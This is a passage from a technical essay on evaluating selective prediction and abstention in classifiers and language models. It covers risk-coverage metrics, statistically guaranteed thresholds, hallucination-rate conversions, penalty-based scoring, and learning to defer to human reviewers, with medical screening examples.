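ECUAS$_1$ is the error rate plus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). ECUAS$_0$ has no upper limit, because the penalty for a wrong answer goes to infinity as the confidence in it approaches 100%. Like AUARC, ECUAS$_0$ can therefore depend heavily on a few confident errors or wrong labels.

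These measures require probabilities, so suppose we recalibrate scores A and B on the same ten answers. A then gives its first eight answers a 12.5% chance of being wrong and its last two a 100% chance, while B gives its first four a 0% chance and its last six a 50% chance. ECUAS$_1$ is 0.39 for A and 0.45 for B, so A is better by that measure. ECUAS$_0$ is 0.51 for both, and B is much better by AUARC. With ECUAS, the evaluator still has to choose how much weight to give low rejection costs, but readers can see that choice and disagree with it.

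Estienne and colleagues tested the measures on 455 trivia questions whose answers people had checked. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, token probabilities and stated confidence had almost the same AURC, 0.025 and 0.024. But ECUAS$_0$ was 0.272 for token probabilities and 0.462 for stated confidence, mainly because the stated values were less useful as probabilities. With ECUAS$_1$, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.182 and 0.188, so the gap came mostly from the heavy weight that $n = 0$ gives to confident errors.

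They also recalibrated VGG19, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. This lowered ECUAS$_0$, divided by its value for a system that ignores the image, from 0.312 to 0.180. The AURC hardly changed, rising from 0.0075 to 0.0081.

That improvement leads to better decisions if the operator uses $1 - g$ directly as the threshold, but it adds almost nothing if the operator tunes the threshold on labelled data, because tuning already corrects for the wrong confidence values. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not be appropriate when the threshold is tuned.

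If the evaluator can narrow $g$ to a plausible range, a simpler option is to average the lowest cost over that range, which doesn't require weights for every possible cost. For $g$ between 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.16 for score A and 0.18 for score B. For $g$ between 0.05 and 0.15, it is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B.

### Better ranking with worse calibration

*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* reports a case in which, between ranking and calibration, one improved while the other worsened. It compares a single neural network with an ensemble that averages that network's probabilities with those of a second network. The networks classified 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal.

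| | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.0247 | 0.0339 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Abnormal images classified as normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal images classified as abnormal | 21 | 11 |

The ensemble's AURC was about half that of the single network and was lower in all five splits of the data. But the ensemble's calibration error was higher in four of the five splits. According to the study, averaging pulls confidence values toward the middle of the range. This makes them less accurate as probabilities, but it also lowers the confidence of errors that only one of the networks makes.

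A clinic that chose its threshold using labelled images would benefit from the better ranking. If averaging had made the ensemble underconfident, a clinic that applied Chow's rule to the ensemble's probabilities could reject too many images. Recalibrating the averaged probabilities could fix this without changing the ranking. The study recalibrated each network separately before averaging, which doesn't guarantee that the average is calibrated.

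The coverage before the first error makes the difference look larger than it is. It depends on the position of a single image in each ranking, and it comes from the five splits pooled together. The lower AURC in every split is more reliable evidence.

### Errors that cost different amounts

The ensemble made fewer errors overall, but it missed more abnormal images. Suppose missing an abnormal image is $w$ times as bad as a false alarm. Without rejection, the single network's errors then have a total weight of $10w + 21$, and the ensemble's have a total weight of $14w + 11$. The single network is therefore better if $w$ is more than 2.5, which seems likely in cancer screening. AURC can't show this because it counts both kinds of error equally.

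*UtilityBench* addresses the same problem for language models by giving each question its own cost. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $L$, and refusing an answerable question loses $C$. For an answerable question, the model should answer if its probability of being correct is at least

$$\frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

When the penalty for refusing is $C = 2$, a model needs 86% confidence to answer if the penalty for an error is 20, and 97% if it is 100. If the penalty for an error is only 2, the model should always answer, because refusing carries the same penalty. A single confidence threshold can't fit all these cases, so the operator needs separate thresholds for different kinds of question, or a score that combines confidence with the penalty for an error.

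The benchmark's main measure, UtilityAUC, replaces responses with refusals a few at a time, starting with the lowest-scored, and averages the total utility over all coverage levels. It then rescales the result relative to the worst and best possible values.

UtilityAUC requires a penalty for failure on each of the benchmark's 15,000 questions. Language models compared four questions at a time and picked those where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences, and a statistical model turned these choices into penalties. When 25 people made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions, their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the language models' ranking. That is good enough to separate trivial errors from serious ones, but the exact penalties are uncertain. The penalty for a refusal is also a choice, and the ranking of 20 models changed little for values between 0.5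 and 4 but substantially from 16 upward.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but its UtilityAUC was lower, at 0.730 against 0.823. This is partly because of unequal penalties, but also because half of the benchmark's questions should be refused, and Gemini refused 92% of those while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. The main comparison used no confidence scores beyond whether the model answered or refused, so it is little evidence of how well the models rank their answers.

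Without estimating the harm a wrong answer to each question would do, an operator can sort questions into two or three levels of seriousness and plot a separate accuracy-rejection curve for each level. The curves would show whether the serious questions need a stricter threshold.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gives 95% accuracy on a test set may give less on new questions, even of the same kind. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When should we trust the annotation?*, about software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. Choosing the threshold that just meets a target error rate on held-out data ignores chance variation, so the true error rate can easily be higher than the target.

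The solution is to use an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Suppose a system accepted 300 answers and none were wrong. If the true error rate were $r$, the chance of no errors would be $(1-r)^{300}$, which is 5% when $r$ is about 1%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With one error, the bound is 1.6%, and with three it is 2.6%. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound.

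The calculation is valid only if the operator chose the threshold without looking at these labels. In the Pap smear study, the ensemble classified about 668 images correctly before its first error. Setting the threshold just before that error ensures that these accepted images contain no errors, whatever the true error rate is, so the 0.45% bound the calculation would give is not valid.

Gogulapati describes a procedure that avoids this problem:

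1. Fix the model, the confidence score and a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any labels in the calibration set, a separate set of labelled cases.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted cases in the calibration set and the errors among them, and calculate the upper bound.
3. Make each bound stricter to allow for the number of thresholds tested. With 20 thresholds and a total error probability of 5%, each bound has to hold with 99.75% confidence.
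4. Among the thresholds whose bound is no higher than the target, choose the one that accepts the most cases. If there is none, the data can't support the guarantee.

The third step requires more data. With 20 thresholds, finding no errors in 300 accepted answers gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the error rate instead of 1.0%, and reaching 1% takes about 600 accepted answers without an error.

Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration-set size on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, a threshold on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. The error rate was well below the target because the bound is conservative. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores couldn't meet the target. It was hard to meet with so few images because, after the correction for 315 combinations, a threshold had to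 accept at least 171 of them without an error.

The same difficulty arises with language models. In *I-CALM* (2026), the procedure rejected every answer from GPT-5 mini on a set of factual questions when the target error rate was 10%, because the calibration set was small and the correction for multiple thresholds was strict.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) tested a similar method on seven language models. They used semantic entropy from ten samples per question as the uncertainty score, and repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets. The table shows the results for four of the models on trivia questions, with a target error rate of 5% and the Clopper-Pearson bound.

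| Model | Error rate without rejection | Answers accepted | Error rate of accepted answers | Splits with no valid threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 3.7% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 3.8% | 34 |

Qwen2.5-14B had to reject more than a third of its answers to reduce its error rate from 8.8% to 4.0%. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate but could answer more questions at the same target error rate, so accuracy alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

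The type of bound also affects whether a valid threshold can be found. With a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, Qwen2.5-14B had no valid threshold in any of the 100 splits. At 95% confidence and with 300 accepted answers, that bound adds 7.1 percentage points to the observed error rate, even if none of the answers are wrong. The Clopper-Pearson bound adds only 1.0 point when none are wrong.

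Dong and Shinnou's proof corrects for the number of thresholds, but they leave the correction out of their experiments, arguing that the thresholds can be tested in a fixed order. A valid fixed-order test has to stop at the first threshold that fails. Their published algorithm instead checks every threshold and keeps the last one that passes, so the proven guarantee doesn't cover it.

Even a valid guarantee can mislead when the procedure rarely finds a threshold. The guarantee is that the procedure will choose a bad threshold at most 5% of the time, counting the times when it chooses none. For Vicuna-13B on commonsense questions, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold, and the accepted answers in those splits had an average error rate of 5.5%, above the target. When few calibration sets produce a threshold, those that do often succeed by luck. An operator who keeps drawing new calibration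 sets until one passes therefore loses the guarantee.

The guarantee also applies only to errors as the correctness function defines them. For the trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference. If that rule accepts some wrong answers, the true error rate can exceed the target while the measured one stays below it.

### When the data change

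All of these guarantees depend on new questions coming from the same source as the calibration questions. If the mix of questions changes, a threshold can stop meeting its target even if the model hasn't changed.

Suppose a system accepts 80% of its answers to easy questions and 40% of its answers to hard questions. Of the accepted answers, 1% are wrong on easy questions and 20% are wrong on hard ones. In the calibration set, 90% of questions are easy.

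| | 90% easy questions | 50% easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 76% | 60% |
| Error rate of accepted answers | 2.0% | 7.3% |

A large calibration set could support a guarantee of at most 5% error on the original mix. After the mix changes, the error rate is well above 5%. More calibration data from the original mix wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise bound on the error rate for that mix.

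The Pap smear data show how large such an effect could be. Almost three quarters of the images in that dataset are abnormal, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal. The single network misclassified 1.5% of the abnormal images and 8.7% of the normal ones. If each model's error rates on abnormal and normal images stayed the same but only 5% of images were abnormal, the single network's overall error rate would rise from 3.4% to 8.3%, and the ensemble's from 2.7% to 4.4%.

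Changes to the system can have the same effect. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee assumes that the model and its sampling settings stay fixed. A new model version or a reworded prompt can shift all the confidence scores, so the operator should recalibrate the threshold after either change.

The operator can detect some shifts without labels. In the example with easy and hard questions, coverage falls from 76% to 60%, which the operator would notice right away. But coverage may not change if the model is confidently wrong, for instance when it gives an answer that was true at training time but is now outdated. To catch these errors, the operator has to regularly label a random sample of accepted answers. In a sample of 200, the original mix of questions would produce about 4 errors and the new mix about 15, so even a small sample would reveal this change.

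## Evaluating models that decline to answer

When a language model answers some questions and replies "I don't know" to the rest, its threshold for answering is built in, and the operator can't change it. Testing the model therefore gives only one pair of values for coverage and selective accuracy, whereas a confidence score would give a full curve. The test doesn't show which answer the model would drop next at a stricter threshold, or how it would have answered the questions it declined.

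An evaluator therefore can't calculate AUROC or AUARC from that point. Joining it to the ends of the plot with straight lines would produce an area, but the evaluator's choice of lines would determine most of it.

### Converting a hallucination rate

Published results for these models often don't give coverage or selective accuracy, but readers can usually work them out. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions called AA-Omniscience and reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate". Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions. Despite its name, this rate isn't the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

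If $a$ is the accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly is $h(1-a)$, so

$$\text{coverage} = a + h(1-a), \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{a}{a + h(1-a)}$$

For example, if a model answers 50% of questions correctly and half of the remaining questions incorrectly, its coverage is 75% and its selective accuracy is 67%. The formulas count partial answers as declined because the two published figures don't distinguish between them.

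The table applies the formulas to four recent models. The figures for the first three come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the hallucination rate for the fourth comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
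|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% (derived) | 50% | 17% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68% (assumed) | 59% | 19% | 87% | 78% |

The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's accuracy in the table is an assumed 68%, which was Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy when that model led the benchmark. If Astra's accuracy were 60% or 75%, its selective accuracy would be 72% or 84%, respectively.

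Carbon's hallucination rate is almost three times Argon's, but its selective accuracy is only about three points lower. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives ten more correct answers than Argon and between two and three more wrong ones.

The hallucination rate depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose one model gets 50% of questions right, gets 10% wrong, and declines the other 40%, while another gets 90% right and 10% wrong and never declines. Their hallucination rates are 20% and 100%, even though they give the same number of wrong answers. The second model has the higher selective accuracy, 90% against 83%.

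A model can also get a low rate by declining almost everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Rates from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15% in September, but its rate was 4% a month later on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed some questions, added others and revised faulty ones for that version. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, only fell from 51% to 50%.

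### What one point shows about ranking

Claude Opus 5.5 has a much higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Carbon, but this doesn't show that it is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It may just use a lower confidence threshold for answering. If Opus declined more questions until its coverage matched Carbon's 63%, its selective accuracy, currently 79%, could end up anywhere from 72% (if it dropped only correct answers) to 100% (if it dropped all its wrong answers first). Carbon's 93% is within that range, so the published figures don't show which model is better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

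They also don't show how well Carbon chose which questions to decline. If it would have got 10% of the declined questions right, its accuracy without declining would be 62%, so declining raised accuracy by 31 points. If it would have got 90% of them right, declining raised accuracy by only one point. The second case is unlikely on hard questions, but ruling it out would require Carbon's answers to the questions it declined.

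### The selection trap

Some models decline certain questions and attach a confidence score to the rest. Calculating AUROC on the answered questions alone can penalise a model for declining questions it would have got wrong.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and, when its answers are ranked from most to least confident, the errors are in positions 5, 9 and 10. Its AUROC is 0.857, because 18 of the 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are in the right order. If the model instead declines the last two questions, it avoids two errors, but its AUROC falls to 0.571 because the remaining error still ranks above three of the seven correct answers.

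| | All ten answered | Last two declined |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| Accuracy of answers given | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| AUROC | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| AUARC | 0.884 | 0.921 |
| Normalised AUARC | 0.78 | 0.42 |

The model's knowledge and its ordering of the questions are the same in both columns. AUROC falls because declining to answer removes the errors that were easiest to detect. AUARC rises because the remaining answers are more accurate, but AUARC normalised between its random and oracle values falls sharply.

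The distortion can also reward bad decisions. Score B from the earlier ten-answer example ranked the answers ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓, with an AUROC of 0.667. If the model declines the last two questions, it loses two correct answers and its accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%, but its AUROC on the remaining answers rises to 0.933.

Counting every declined question as an error with the lowest confidence doesn't fix this. It would raise score B's AUROC to 0.96 by treating the two declined questions as errors ranked below every correct answer, even though the model would have answered both correctly.

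Excluding declined questions also leaves fewer wrong answers, which makes the AUROC estimate less precise. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Gemini 4 Argon answered only about 60 of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 wrongly. If its answers came with confidence scores and the AUROC was 0.80, the standard error would be about 0.035. Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 520 wrong answers, so its standard error at the same AUROC would be about 0.012.

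### Requiring an answer to every question

The evaluator can fix this by asking the model for its best answer and a confidence score on every question, including those it would otherwise decline. The test can be run twice, first with the option to decline and then without it. The run without the option gives a full accuracy-rejection curve, and the run with it gives a point to plot on the same axes. If the point is well above the curve, the model's decisions to decline contain information that its confidence score lacks. If it is well below, a threshold on the score would do better than the model's decisions.

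Requiring an answer can change how the model behaves. *UtilityBench* didn't use stated confidence in its main comparison of 20 models, partly because asking for it adds variability and interferes with the models' behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues found that models often passed on questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher. A model's stated confidence may therefore be a poor guide to what it does when free to decline.

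As a check, the evaluator can compare the model's accuracy in the two runs on the questions it answered in both. If accuracy is 85% in the first run and 80% in the second, the curve describes a somewhat different system from the one in use. If the model still declines a few questions in the second run, the evaluator can calculate each measure twice, counting those questions first as wrong and then as correct, to see how much they change the result.

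Developers can also avoid the problem when they build the system. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) check scientific claims with a component that always produces a verdict, then use a separate confidence score to decide whether to release it. They can produce the whole curve by changing the threshold on that score, without retraining. Luo and colleagues also have the model attach a confidence to every answer, and they apply the threshold outside the model.

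### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no correct answer. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, since he won only one, and "How long will the drive take?" can't be answered without a starting point and a destination. A model should respond to such questions by declining, correcting the premise or asking for the missing detail.

The usual accuracy-rejection curve does not distinguish between declining a question that has no answer and declining one that the model could have answered. Any direct answer to an unanswerable question counts as an error, but declining it counts only as a rejection. Suppose a system declines 20% of questions and gets all the others right. It has 80% coverage and 100% selective accuracy whether the declined questions had no answer, in which case the system is perfect, or were all answerable, in which case it failed to help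 with a fifth of the questions.

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models recognise such questions. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective answers or outdated information. In tests of 20 models, larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made them on average 24% worse at declining.

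*UtilityBench* uses 7,500 questions from AbstentionBench and 7,500 answerable ones from 17 other datasets. Clarifying questions and corrections of false premises count as declining. We can calculate coverage and selective accuracy for the answerable questions from the published rates:

| Model | Answerable questions answered | Correct among those | Unanswerable questions answered | Correct among all answers |
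|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 77% | 80% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 77% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, thinking off | 88% | 69% | 21% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high thinking | 96% | 80% | 37% | 57% |

On answerable questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar selective accuracy, but Sol has much higher coverage. Most of Gemini's lead in the last column comes from the unanswerable questions, which make up half of the benchmark. If they made up 5%, and each model's results on each kind of question stayed the same, the lead would shrink from 17 points to 4. A developer should therefore weight the two kinds of question by how often users ask them.

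The two rows for GPT-5.6 Luna show an effect similar to the one in AbstentionBench. When the model reasoned before replying, it had higher coverage and selective accuracy on answerable questions, but it also answered many more unanswerable ones. The other three models tested also had higher selective accuracy on answerable questions and answered more unanswerable ones when they reasoned first. MiMo V2.5 answered 42% of unanswerable questions with reasoning, up from 18% without it.

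The two abilities can be measured separately by reporting an accuracy-rejection curve for the answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions the model answers. A single curve needs a rule that gives credit for declining correctly. *UtilityBench* gives a correct decline one point, the same as a correct answer. Declining is correct for half of the questions and loses two points on each of the others, so a model that declines everything averages −0.5 points. Its utility is therefore defined, although its selective accuracy is not.

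Another option is to treat "this can't be answered" as an answer with its own confidence score. Abdaljalil and colleagues do this with the verdict "not enough information". This verdict differs from abstaining because a system can be confident that the evidence is insufficient, whereas a system that abstains is too unsure to give any verdict.

Their score doesn't measure this confidence well, though. They split a claim into conditions, measure how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each essential one, and use the strongest result as the confidence in the verdict. If the evidence clearly supports one condition and doesn't mention another, the verdict is "not enough information", but it gets high confidence from the supported condition.

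### How scoring rules shape abstention

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score.

Gemini 4 Argon's September results show how much guessing can raise accuracy. Argon got 50% of the questions right and about 7.5% wrong, and declined the other 42.5%. If it had guessed on those and been right a fifth of the time, its accuracy would have risen to 58.5%, and its wrong answers to about 41.5% of all questions.

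The same incentive exists in training. Luo and colleagues describe a common method that gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and note that models trained this way are often overconfident.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence is above a target $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

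$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. This is Chow's rule written as a marking scheme. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%. They want established benchmarks to adopt such penalties, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave most leaderboards rewarding guesses.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can determine which model scores higher. On the September version of AA-Omniscience, which had a penalty of 1, Argon's net score was 42 and GPT-6 Astra's was 43. Argon answered 57.5% of the questions with 87% selective accuracy, while Astra answered 82% with 77% selective accuracy. With a penalty of 3, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6 for the same responses. With a penalty of 9, both would score below zero, which is worse than declining every question. The models might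 have declined more if the prompt had stated the higher penalties, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to include the confidence target.

Stating several targets would also help with the single-point problem. Running the same questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90% gives three coverages and three selective accuracies, enough for a rough curve, although a model that ignores the target would give nearly the same point three times. The evaluator can also check whether the model declines more questions as the target rises, and whether it still answers at 50% the questions it answered at 90%.

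A single target still treats every error as equally serious, which is the problem that *UtilityBench* addresses by giving each question its own penalty.

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers or let models decline. AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. At launch, the best model had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though a new question set had lowered most models' scores. The penalty may not have caused this improvement, because models also learned more facts over that year. Artificial Analysis's Decision Index also includes a multiple-choice test that lets models decline.

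Artificial Analysis' main Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This discourages guessing, but it can also penalise learning. Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right and 15% wrong and declines 10%, so its hallucination rate is 60%. It then learns the answers to a tenth of the questions it had declined. Accuracy rises to 76%, but the hallucination rate also rises, to 62.5%, because the same wrong answers are now a larger share of the responses that aren't correct. The index gains 0.1 points for accuracy and loses 0.125 for hallucination, while the net score rises by one point. At GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59%, learning declined answers in this way would lower the index at any accuracy above 70.5%.

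## Evaluating systems that pass cases to people

When a system defers, a person decides the rejected case, and that decision can also be wrong. The accuracy of the whole system is therefore

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{selective accuracy} + \text{rejection rate} \times \text{human accuracy on the rejected cases}$$

Suppose a model keeps 70% of cases and is right on 92% of them. People are right on 90% of all cases, but on only 70% of those the model passes to them, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. The system's accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.92 + 0.3 \times 0.70$, or 85.4%, which is 4.6 points lower than that of people working alone. Using people's overall accuracy in the second term would give 91.4% and make the system look better than people working alone.

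The formula can be rearranged to compare the system with each of its parts:

$$\text{system} - \text{people alone} = \text{coverage} \times (\text{selective accuracy} - \text{human accuracy on the accepted cases})$$

$$\text{system} - \text{model alone} = \text{rejection rate} \times (\text{human accuracy} - \text{model accuracy, both on the rejected cases})$$

In the example, people would be right on 98.6% of the cases the model keeps, so the system is more accurate than people alone only if the model's selective accuracy is above 98.6%. Below that, the system may still be worth using because it saves people 70% of their work. If the model would have been right on 60% of the rejected cases, passing them to people raises overall accuracy by three points.

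AUROC and AUARC don't measure the accuracy of the people who review the cases a model passes on. Two hospitals could use the same model and threshold on the same kinds of cases and get the same AUROC and AUARC, but have system accuracies of 85.4% and 91.4% because one hospital's reviewers are more accurate.

### Which cases to pass on

When a model passes a case to a person, the chance of a right decision becomes the person's chance of getting that case right instead of the model's. If a reviewer has time for only one of the following four cases, a confidence threshold selects the wrong one.

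| Case | Chance the model is right | Chance the person is right | Gain from passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The model is least sure about case 1, but the person is even more likely to get it wrong. Giving the person case 3 instead raises the expected number of right decisions from 2.80 to 3.00. It is best to hand over the case where the person's advantage over the model is greatest. A confidence threshold selects that case if the person is equally accurate on every case, or if their advantage shrinks steadily as the model's confidence rises.

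If each referral has a cost, the rule in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) is to pass a case to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least that cost. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that people can have an advantage even over a model that makes the best possible use of its input when they have information the model lacks. For example, a doctor may be able to examine the patient.

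A good confidence score can't make up for poor decisions by the person or model that receives the cases. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast decision model passed its least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. For a fast model that was already more accurate than the slow one, this worked better than passing on decisions at random, but never better than using the fast model alone.

### Learning to defer

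Developers can train a system to estimate the person's advantage instead of only the model's confidence. This is called learning to defer, and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a widely used method. They add one output to a classifier, which stands for "defer", and train it on examples that have both a true label $y$ and an expert's decision. The loss for each example is

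$$-\log p_y - \mathbf{1}[\text{expert is right}]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The second term lets the classifier also lower its loss by giving more probability to deferring. This term disappears when the expert is wrong, so the classifier then learns only to predict the label. With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, training produces the best possible rule, which defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier.

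Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 images that about 50 crowdworkers each had labelled. They drew from those labels to simulate a typical annotator, who was 95.2% accurate. Their baseline trained one model to classify the images and another to predict whether the annotator would be right. It then used the answer from the classifier or the annotator, whichever had the higher estimated chance of being right. The last column of the table is calculated with the system-accuracy formula.

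| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Annotator's accuracy on passed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% | about 93% |
| Separate estimates | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% | about 91% |

With both methods, accuracy on the images passed to the annotator was below 95.2%, and it was lowest when the system passed fewer images. The baseline did slightly worse than the annotator alone. Learning to defer did better, but it sent the annotator more than twice as many images, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for the same amount of human work.

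### Learned deferral and thresholds on language models

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The committees and the model were often wrong on different questions, so always picking the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

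Shi and colleagues tried three ways of choosing between the model's answer and the committee's. The first used the committee's answer when the model's confidence was below a threshold, and the second used the answer from whichever source was more confident. The third used two logistic regressions to predict from both confidence scores whether each source was right. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

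The learned rule had no clear advantage over the threshold. With Gemini 3 Flash and agreement among samples as the confidence score, the threshold used the committee's answer on 54 of 3,163 test questions and corrected 15 of the model's errors. The learned rule never used the committee, so it corrected none of the 418 errors that the committee could have corrected. Choosing the answer from whichever was more confident, the model or the committee, corrected 86 errors. But that rule needs the committee's confidence, so people have to answer every question first and the system saves them no work. The comparison rule in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) has the same limitation.

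A router that sees only the question avoids this problem. Shi and colleagues trained one for the model Qwen3.5-9B, using past results to predict whether people or the model would do better. It sent 95.8% of questions to people, and only 13 more questions were answered correctly than if people had answered them all.

The results also show why a model's low confidence is an unreliable reason to pass a question to a person. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five sampled answers agreed. Among the questions that only Sonnet or only people answered correctly, people were right on 33 of 50 in a test of cultural knowledge, but Sonnet was right on 17 of 28 in a set of reasoning problems.

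Results are more favourable when the "expert" is another model. Kondadadi and Ortega (2026), in *L2D-Clinical*, trained a rule for passing medical text from a small specialised classifier to GPT-5-nano. Its F1 score was 0.928 for detecting drug side effects, against 0.921 for a fixed confidence threshold, and 0.980 against 0.971 for classifying treatment outcomes. Both differences are below 0.01, and they warn that differences this small may not be statistically significant. On the side-effects task, the fixed threshold was the strictest they tried, but it passed on only 2.2% of the texts, compared with 7.0% for the learned rule, so a stricter threshold might have closed the gap.

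Learned rules seem most useful when the expert's accuracy varies across kinds of cases. Soen and colleagues compared methods on image classifiers, using a second classifier as the expert. A confidence threshold did about as well as the learned rules on clean data, but it did very badly on skin images when the expert had been trained mainly on certain classes.

### CoDoC and breast screening

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues introduced in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often a diagnostic model and clinicians were right at each value of the model's score. It then sends clinicians the new cases whose scores fall in the range where clinicians did better. It needs only the scores, the clinicians' opinions and the confirmed diagnoses, so a hospital can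 add it to a commercial model without retraining that model.

On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two people read each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. CoDoC missed the same share of cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial models.

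These results come from replaying old cases, so the clinicians' opinions were already on record and deferral couldn't influence them. A later randomised trial in Sweden, MASAI, tested a more cautious design, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the AI's risk score mainly determined whether a second one did. In its first results, from about 80,000 women, AI-supported screening reduced the number of readings by 44% and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard screening. The trial supports using a model to direct people's attention, but it didn't test letting the model decide cases alone.

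### Assuming that reviewers are always right

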